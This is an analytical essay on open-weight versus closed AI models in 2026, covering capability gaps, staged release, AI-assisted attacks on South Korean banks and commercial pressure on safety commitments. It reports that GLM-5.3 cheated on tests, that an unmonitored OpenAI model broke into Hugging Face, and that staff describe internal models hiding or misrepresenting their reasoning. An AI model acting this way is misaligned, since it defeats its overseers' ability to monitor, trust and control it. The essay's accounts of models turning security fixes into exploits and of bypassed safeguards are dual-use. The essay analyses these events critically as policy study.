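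CAISI (2026) estimated a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. UK AISI estimates the gap for hacking ability alone, as do Lee and Barry at Epoch AI (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

| Estimate | Published | Ability | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | General | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, average since January | May 2026 | General | 4 |
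| yaroslavvb, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | General | 3.4 |
| UK AISI, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 |

The two estimates from May 2026 differ by a factor of two. Epoch AI averaged over the best open models at each point, while CAISI looked at one model. The choice of tests probably matters as well. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found open models 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so I trust the private tests more.

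Some of the disagreement is only about which date to count from. Epoch AI's cyber estimate of six to seven months seems to count back from October, but GLM-5.3 came out in August, when the closed models it roughly matched were four or five months old. UK AISI gives a range because GLM-5.2 did about as well as a four-month-old Claude model on narrow cyber tasks, but only as well as a seven-month-old one elsewhere in the tests. Through most of 2025, the institute had put the cyber gap at six to ten months.

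Benchmarks may also overstate how well open models do ordinary work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the October successor to Kimi K3 scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. But Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own office that autumn, the open ones struggled even with well-defined tasks.

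There is much less evidence for biology. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) lists biological misuse and hacking as dangers of removable guardrails, but it reports a gap only for cyber. Epoch AI's list also has an estimate for cyber but none for biology. A general lag of four to eight months is therefore only a reasonable first guess for biology.

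### Has an open model reached Mythos Preview?

GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, came close to Mythos Preview within five months. It scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, against 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, though Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores are based on only a few tests. In a direct comparison reported by Blanco (2026), GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If the attempts were independent, a difference of six could easily be due to chance. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the models against which Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start "have now arrived".

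Such scores can overstate a model's skill if the model cheats on the test. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out multistage attacks, but that the model broke its instructions in separate tests.

The evidence is clearer for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it matched Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range. Mythos 5 was the successor to Mythos Preview, so an open-weight model has reached the level at which Anthropic first restricted access, at least on these tests. Closed models have improved in the meantime, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra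 both scoring 171 on Epoch AI's cyber index in October.

### What a head start is worth

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders time. Let L be the number of months before attackers can download an equally capable model, and P the number of months defenders need to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix onto people's computers. If everyone gets the model on the first day, a flaw stays open to AI-assisted attack for up to P months. If the company restricts the model and attackers have nothing as good in the meantime, the exposure falls to:

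P − L months, or zero if P is less than L

A restriction therefore gives full protection only when P is smaller than L. When P is larger, it still shortens the exposure by L months. Mythos Preview appeared on 7 April. GLM-5.3's weights were out by early September and Kimi K3.1 Pro's in November, so L was between five and seven months. The table uses seven months and invented values of P:

| Defender | P | Exposure without restriction | Exposure with restriction |
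|---|---|---|---|
| Software company with engineers ready | 1 month | 1 month | None |
| Overloaded volunteer project | 12 months | 12 months | 5 months |
| Hospital with equipment that it rarely updates | 60 months | 60 months | 53 months |

In Project Glasswing, Mozilla's case was close to the first row. Open-source maintainers, however, still had most of Anthropic's reports to patch in early November, when L had run out. The restriction gave maintainers extra time to patch the flaws in those reports, leaving aside the false alarms, but nobody had yet managed to use it.

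A published security fix can also help attackers before it reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model worked out what each fix repaired and turned the flaw into a working attack on six recent releases, for roughly $1,000 of computing each. Loading a web page would have let the attacker read a victim's files and steal saved passwords.

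Restricting the next Mythos would not help with this problem, because the open model is already good enough. Developers have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, or keep security fixes private until the update is ready. Even Mozilla, which had engineers ready, left its users exposed for a while after each fix became public.

Delay looks much less useful in biology. No software update protects people from a new pathogen, and vaccines, protective equipment and better controls on DNA orders can take years. A lead of four to eight months would cover little of that time. Delay is still worth having, but if a model could really help someone make a biological weapon, this is an argument for never publishing its weights rather than publishing them half a year later.

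### What developers did before publishing

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss in August 2025 is still the most thorough public test done before a release of weights. These were the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and it assumed that someone would try to retrain them for harm. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried this themselves before the release. For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve security puzzles with programming tools.

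The altered model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High risk level in both fields. It might have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open models, but did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI used these results in deciding to publish.

OpenAI's test is much better than checking whether the model refuses, because it measures what the model can still do once the refusals are gone. But OpenAI could use only the training methods of 2025, and the weights will still be available when better methods exist. Comparing each release with existing open models also allows every developer to add a small increase. If five releases in a row each raise the available ability by 5%, the total increase is about 28%.

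Moonshot tried to remove Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by cutting hacking data before it published the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Maier calls the company's account of how it measured and reduced the model's exploit writing frank and unusual for a launch post, but notes that nobody outside the company could check its numbers until the weights appeared.

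In principle, this is sturdier than teaching a model to refuse, since an attacker would have to teach it the missing skill. UK AISI's result suggests that Moonshot didn't remove enough. In July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in the joint government test, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Yet its trimmed successor matched Mythos 5 that autumn. Perhaps working through a network depends less on writing new exploits, or perhaps general improvements outweighed the cuts. Running both models on the same ranges could test these explanations.

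Z.ai briefly withheld GLM-5.3's weights, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving that reason for a delay. The delay was a real step, but it does not seem to have made the published model much safer, given how easily Anthropic bypassed the safeguards. DeepSeek has given outsiders less to judge, and the Future of Life Institute gave it a failing grade on safety frameworks that summer.

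Meta moved in the other direction. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open-source AI "the path forward" when the company released its largest Llama model. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He mentioned safety, but Meta had started spending far more on its models, so it also had a commercial reason not to give them away.

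### The attacks on South Korean banks

Between late September and early October 2026, a hacker broke into several South Korean financial companies. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) named Shinhan Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank among the targets. According to Avis's *Papers at the Front Door* (2026), data on about 68,000 people leaked from seven firms and some systems went down.

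In *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike reports that it found the hacker's folders open on the internet. They held session records from Claude Code and settings for ARTEX, a free Chinese program that uses AI to search for and break into vulnerable systems. CrowdStrike thinks, with moderate confidence, that the hacker may be a 26-year-old in China's Guangdong province. The hacker had also asked an AI assistant for a CV that listed the results of the attacks.

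Headlines about Claude made it easy to misunderstand which models he used. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, and AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) both named Anthropic's tool alongside ARTEX. But Claude Code is a program on the user's computer, and users can connect it to models from other companies. CrowdStrike's description, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), allows a more exact list:

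| Model | Developer | Role | Who could have cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4.1-flash | DeepSeek | Main model behind ARTEX | The probable reseller, or whoever supplied it |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Extra sessions in Claude Code | The host, if there was one |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | Extra sessions in Claude Code | The provider of the account |
| Any Claude model | Anthropic | Unclear | Anthropic, if he used one |

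Several companies could probably have interrupted the attacker. He seems to have bought access to his main model, made by DeepSeek, through a reseller instead of downloading the published weights and running it himself. A monitor should recognise requests to break into named banks more easily than most. But DeepSeek may have seen only the reseller's account, and the reseller had little reason to look at his requests. CrowdStrike, rather than a model provider, publicly traced the campaign.

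It is much less likely that any of them could have stopped him for good. If xAI had banned him, he would still have had DeepSeek and GLM-5.3. If every host had refused him, he could have rented servers and run GLM-5.3 himself. That would have taken more money and skill, which might have deterred someone careless enough to leave his folders open but would not have stopped a better organised group.

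Avis argues that identity checks would not have helped, because the hacker wasn't hiding and investigators found him without them. That is true of finding him afterwards, but a check before access might have kept him off the closed models. It could not have kept him off ARTEX or a downloaded model. The case therefore supports monitoring by hosts and resellers more than it supports identity checks for every user.

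### The case for open weights

Researchers need a model's weights, not just API access, for most work on how it works inside or whether its safeguards survive retraining. UK AISI lists safety research among the benefits of open models, along with private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks and open collaboration. The study of Firefox fixes is an example of research that benefits from open models, since a closed model's filters would probably have blocked much of the work.

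A developer could give vetted researchers deeper access without publishing the model's weights. That would cover many projects, but the developer would choose who examines its model, and a student abroad with a good idea would be unlikely to get access.

Events in 2026 strengthened the argument for independence most. The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off every customer at once. Nobody can do that to a hospital that runs its own copy of a model, and the hospital doesn't have to let another company store its patients' data. Avis mentions Kolibri, which the German company Aleph Alpha published in October for public bodies and industries that don't want their data in American or Chinese clouds. But one independent estimate ranked Kolibri's quality behind that of at least twenty other models. Many organisations could accept that, because sorting documents or answering routine questions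 doesn't require a Mythos-class model.

Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. CrowdStrike built its defensive product, SafeMind, on open models from Nvidia. Security firms quoted in CRN's *Open Models, Harnesses Key To Making AI-Powered Security ‘Sustainable’* (2026) saw cost as a large part of the appeal. Smaller organisations that can't afford a frontier model, or don't qualify for one, gain most from using open models for defence. Fasano and colleagues warned about GLM-5.3 but accepted that it could help defenders.

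Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated, saying that a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can. The values of P above are consistent with his view: a cheap model helps a defender find flaws, but repairing them is the slow part.

The remaining argument is that open models add little danger beyond the tools attackers already have. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, pointed out on 6 October that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 more than a month after Z.ai published its weights. According to Blanco, Lambert thought this weakened the case for a ban. In its report on the banks, published on 7 October, CrowdStrike included GLM-5.3 among the hacker's tools.

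The timing of the attack was unlucky for Lambert, but it doesn't refute him, because the hacker did most of the work with another model and a free program and might well have succeeded without GLM-5.3. Lambert's argument is weaker where it relies on the lack of evidence. A company that hosts a model can sometimes trace an attack to an account, as Anthropic did with the Chinese espionage group, but an attacker who runs a private copy leaves no such records unless he is careless. We would therefore expect few attributed attacks whether open models are rarely misused or their misuse is hard to detect.

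The danger a release adds also depends on what people can already download. GLM-5.3 was the first open model at its level, and publishing it ended the head start for everyone. Z.ai could not have undone the release if the results had been worse than expected. Publishing another model at that level now changes little. Governments have so far paid more attention to closed models. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk reportedly doesn't cover open models, although a review before release would matter most for the first open model to reach a new level.

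## Does commercial pressure weaken these practices?

One company's release can change how another treats its own models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. By the autumn of 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro may well have fitted that description, yet OpenAI made its cyber safeguards stricter that year. Commercial pressure could weaken the access practices in four main ways, and each would leave different evidence:

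| Pressure | What it could weaken | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| A race to release first | Testing, and the length of each release stage | Tests shrink or safety documents slip when a rival is about to launch |
| Customers who prefer fewer questions | Identity checks and record-keeping | A company relaxes a rule after losing customers to a rival without one |
| The cost of review | Monitoring | A company leaves traffic unchecked to save computing or staff |
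| Investors' expectations | The decision to hold a model back | Release dates follow fundraising instead of test results |

The best evidence would be internal records, such as the minutes of a meeting on whether to launch, but companies don't publish them. Outsiders have to rely mostly on dates, changes in wording and a few candid remarks.

### Testing and the race to release

OpenAI spent about six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its reviews by the spring of 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that the company could now improve its models more often and had built automated tests to keep up, alongside slower expert examinations. The pace of releases was therefore affecting how OpenAI tested. A shorter review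 isn't always worse, because automated tests can cover a lot in a day, but it leaves less time to follow up a vague worry, such as testers' unease about the GPT-4o update that OpenAI launched that spring.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes newer cases collected by the Midas Project, a group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety policies. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cyber capability. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its protections against the model itself misbehaving might not appear to meet the standard in its safety framework. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Two outside commentators thought the wording was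 clear, and no independent body could settle the dispute before launch.

Google's case is less certain. On 12 February it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer, and the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the older model still applied, then added that Google had run more. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, the public used a frontier model for seven days before Google published anything on its safety. But the longer reasoning could account for some of the jump in score.

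xAI's case is clearer because its rule contained a number. The company's first framework, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, and the fuller version came in August, six months after xAI's own deadline. Under that version, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model.

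Gallagher concludes that companies tend not to keep safety commitments that conflict with shipping a model. The cases fit that conclusion, but the Midas Project looks for violations and doesn't count the launches where companies kept their commitments. None of the companies admitted to hurrying because of a rival. All three cases concern testing and safety documents, so they are only indirect evidence about access controls. They suggest that the extra attention testing receives has not stopped companies from cutting corners on it.

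### Clauses tied to rivals' conduct

OpenAI added its clause about rivals in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it within a day. Before adjusting its requirements, OpenAI must do four things:

1. Confirm rigorously that the risks have really changed.
2. Acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
3. Judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. Keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

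Outsiders can most easily check the second condition, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced any such adjustment. The third condition gets easier to meet as the situation gets worse, because once a rival's unprotected model is available, one more adds less to the overall risk. The fourth would still allow a large reduction in safeguards. If OpenAI's filters stopped 95% of harmful requests and a rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could drop to 50% and still be more protective. Other companies with the same clause could then lower their safeguards too.

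The clause has a reasonable purpose. If criminals can get the same help elsewhere, a strict filter mainly inconveniences honest users. That argument holds only if the two models are equally useful to a criminal, which OpenAI would have to show.

By contrast, most of Anthropic's clauses about competitors commit the company to do more when its rivals do. The first two cover only what Anthropic calls highly capable models, roughly those that could replace its researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

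| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, such a model and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| All competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

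These commitments don't cover a race in which Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one competitor is careless. That is the most worrying case, and the one in which commercial pressure is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the table doesn't cover, but it does not promise to.

### Why Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train or deploy a model unless adequate safeguards were in place. It gave three reasons: it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the strictest requirements looked very hard for one company to meet alone.

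Biology illustrates the first problem. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. To support the third reason, Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model's weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible".

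Competition was also part of the reasoning. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models.

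The most direct evidence of pressure comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy and later argued for the change from inside the company. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown. Karnofsky did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. But he described how a strict promise can distort the test that triggers it, which is a reason both to change the promise and to have someone else run the test.

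Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as Anthropic going back on earlier commitments. A commenter on Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected more precisely that the old policy had read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have included a condition about competitors from the start. In the post, Karnofsky responded to this kind of criticism by asking people to judge each change on its merits instead of presuming that change is bad. GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but worried that others would use the rewrite as an excuse.

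Karnofsky's standard works for ordinary policies, but a pledge to pause is different because it is valuable only if it is hard to abandon when keeping it becomes expensive. Anthropic feared a situation in which it paused while careless rivals went ahead, and it gave up its pledge even though it acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Competition may explain why Anthropic stopped promising protections that it might never be able to provide, but it doesn't explain why the company also dropped its detailed criteria for vetting trusted users. Anthropic says it implemented its existing safeguards, including access controls for trusted users, on its own and "at reasonable costs". Its case for dropping the criteria therefore depends on its complaint that fixed lists are too rigid.

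### Customers, costs and shareholders

Data retention is the best-documented case of customers changing a safety rule. Anthropic announced a softer version of its 30-day retention rule within two weeks of OpenAI's promise to keep offering zero data retention. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic discussed Fable's retention issues in its filing to investors. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz lists retention among the causes of the slowdown, along with unpopular models, a strong competitor in Astra and possibly the season, but outsiders cannot separate these effects.

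There is no similar case involving identity checks. Both OpenAI and Anthropic tightened them in 2026, when customers could have gone to rivals that asked for less. However, Anthropic has lost at least one large customer over its limits on use. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the US Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models after a clash over military use of Claude. Politics played a large part in that dispute, so it is weak evidence of how an ordinary business would react.

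For the cost of review, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives an actual figure. In August the company expanded the monitoring of its own models during training and testing, and estimated that this added roughly 20% to the computing it monitored. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described this as "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it. If the monitored work were 30% of all OpenAI's computing, for example, the cost would be:

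0.30 × 0.20 = 6% of the total

That is still a lot for a company short of computing power. In September, heavy use of Astra led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, and the computing power it uses for monitoring is not available to subscribers.

OpenAI expanded the monitoring because one of its unreleased models, which nothing had been monitoring, had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, blamed an underestimate of what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which would save money but is also a sensible way to use limited resources. The incident therefore shows that leaving work unchecked is dangerous, but not that OpenAI did so because of cost. Cost is probably less of an obstacle to filtering customers' requests, because Anthropic has cut the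 cost of its filters to a small fraction of what it was.

Investors have little direct control over Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed publicly on 26 October, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust intended to be financially disinterested can choose most of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters through a separate company, so a fund that disliked a delayed release could not outvote them, though it could sell its shares.

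The pressure is more likely to come from the bills. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, which at the third quarter's rate of revenue would be:

800 / (4 × 16.8) ≈ 12 years of revenue

Anthropic can therefore meet these commitments only if it keeps growing or raises more money. But it had about $131 billion on hand, so delaying one model by a few months would not have ruined it. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow development unilaterally and expects to fall behind its rivals unless it uses its models to help build their successors.

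Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic wrote far less about risks to everyone else. This imbalance is weak evidence about Anthropic's priorities, since a prospectus is meant to inform investors.

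### From restricted model to public product

Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale 63 days after announcing that it would withhold Mythos Preview from the public. On 1 June, eight days before the sale began, it confidentially submitted a draft filing for its IPO, according to MLex's *Anthropic submits confidential S-1 to SEC in advance of IPO* (2026). The short gap between the announcement and the sale could reflect rapid improvement in Anthropic's safeguards or a desire for revenue.

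Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, gave the company's explanation in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), saying the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Some evidence supports this. Dataconomy reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had also accepted overcautious filters, and a company that cared only about sales would have been less willing to annoy its customers on the first day.

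Fable 5's price is one reason to think revenue motivated its public release. It cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus 4.8. Partners who had used up their credits paid 2.5 times as much for Mythos Preview, so Fable 5 would earn more once its sales volume exceeded 2.5 times theirs. Sales to the whole public would very probably exceed that. A company preparing to sell shares also has an interest in showing that it can sell its best model.

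The timing of Claude Fable 5's launch was less suspicious than some headlines suggested. Anthropic didn't file publicly for its IPO until late October and went public in November, although The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* placed the launch "days before a potential record IPO". Anthropic could have delayed the launch several more weeks and still had months of sales to show investors.

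Events after the launch don't settle the question. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* accepted that the cautious start was justified but noted that someone seemed to have broken the guardrails shortly after the public release. Anthropic maintains that the technique gave attackers little they couldn't get from weaker models. If so, the safeguards may still have been good enough.

OpenAI moved even faster with Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after warning about the model's cyber capabilities on 7 August, OpenAI planned to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the Critical level and had described the stronger safeguards for its release. The model was on sale by 11 September, at most 35 days after the first warning. A planned share sale is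 therefore not needed to explain a quick change from caution to release. Either competition among developers or rapid work on safeguards would explain both cases.

The record rules out the crudest version of each explanation. Anthropic did not simply drop its restrictions, since it built new safeguards and kept the less restricted model for vetted partners. It also can't have been indifferent to revenue, and it may have doubled the staff working on safeguards because it hoped to launch publicly. The two explanations differ over what Anthropic would have done if the tests had gone badly. To judge that, outsiders would need to know when it set the launch date, what test result it required and whether any result had already delayed the launch. Anthropic published none of this. If it had announced a test threshold in April, outsiders would have had most of the information they needed.

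### Commercial reasons to keep the controls

Commercial pressure also supports some of these practices. Identity checks make it harder for a rival to copy a model, and they reduce unpaid bills and stolen credit. Monitoring and enforcement may limit a company's liability in cases like the lawsuits against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Companies can also sell restricted access as a product. Anthropic charged more for Mythos Preview than for any model it sold to the public that spring.

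Releasing too early can also be expensive. The June suspension cost Anthropic almost three weeks of sales of its best model, and in Fortune's report the cloud analyst David Linthicum treated regulation as an obvious risk for anyone betting on the company. A company that expects the government to intervene has a financial reason to hold back a release before that happens.

These incentives are strongest when the company bears the harm. For instance, Fable 5's safeguards against distillation mainly protect Anthropic's own business. But a hospital hit by ransomware may never learn which model the attacker used, so the developer is unlikely to pay for the damage. Commercial motives should therefore produce strong protection against copying and resale, and weaker protection against untraceable harm to outsiders.

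OpenAI's conduct in August is harder to explain by self-interest. It paused part of its training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and reported "great cost and delays" to its research. The break-in at Hugging Face had embarrassed OpenAI, so protecting its reputation was probably one motive, but a company that put speed above everything would not have paused. The pauses show that OpenAI would accept expense and delays for safety. Because they affected training more than customers' access, they are not evidence that it would turn away paying customers.

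Both companies have since asked for limits that would also bind their rivals. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, reported OpenAI's appeal on 9 September. Two days later, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, described a staff meeting where Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with other developers, though agreement might be difficult. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, proposed shared safety standards but defended competition as a source of progress and a check on concentrated power. Such appeals fit the view that competition keeps any company from slowing down alone, but making them takes little sacrifice while no agreement exists.

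### The staff who doubt that release can be safe

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult or impossible to control in tests, including some that hid their reasoning or misrepresented it. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

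OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It said it had already delayed early training of one recent model to improve security.

Mills relies on anonymous sources and gives no figure for how many employees share these doubts. Their fear about profits is also a prediction. The companies had held these models back until then, which is some evidence of restraint, although a model that staff can't control would also be hard to sell.

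One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the company permanently and sell only products built with them, for science or office work. This amounts to stopping a staged release at its first stage. It would protect the public from customers who misuse the model, and the company could still earn money from it. But it would not prevent harm that starts inside the company. The model that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had never been released. Under this proposal, the developer would have to screen and monitor its own staff and the model. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical development work and have AI search them for threats from staff or models. It promises to report the results publicly, with redactions that it chooses.
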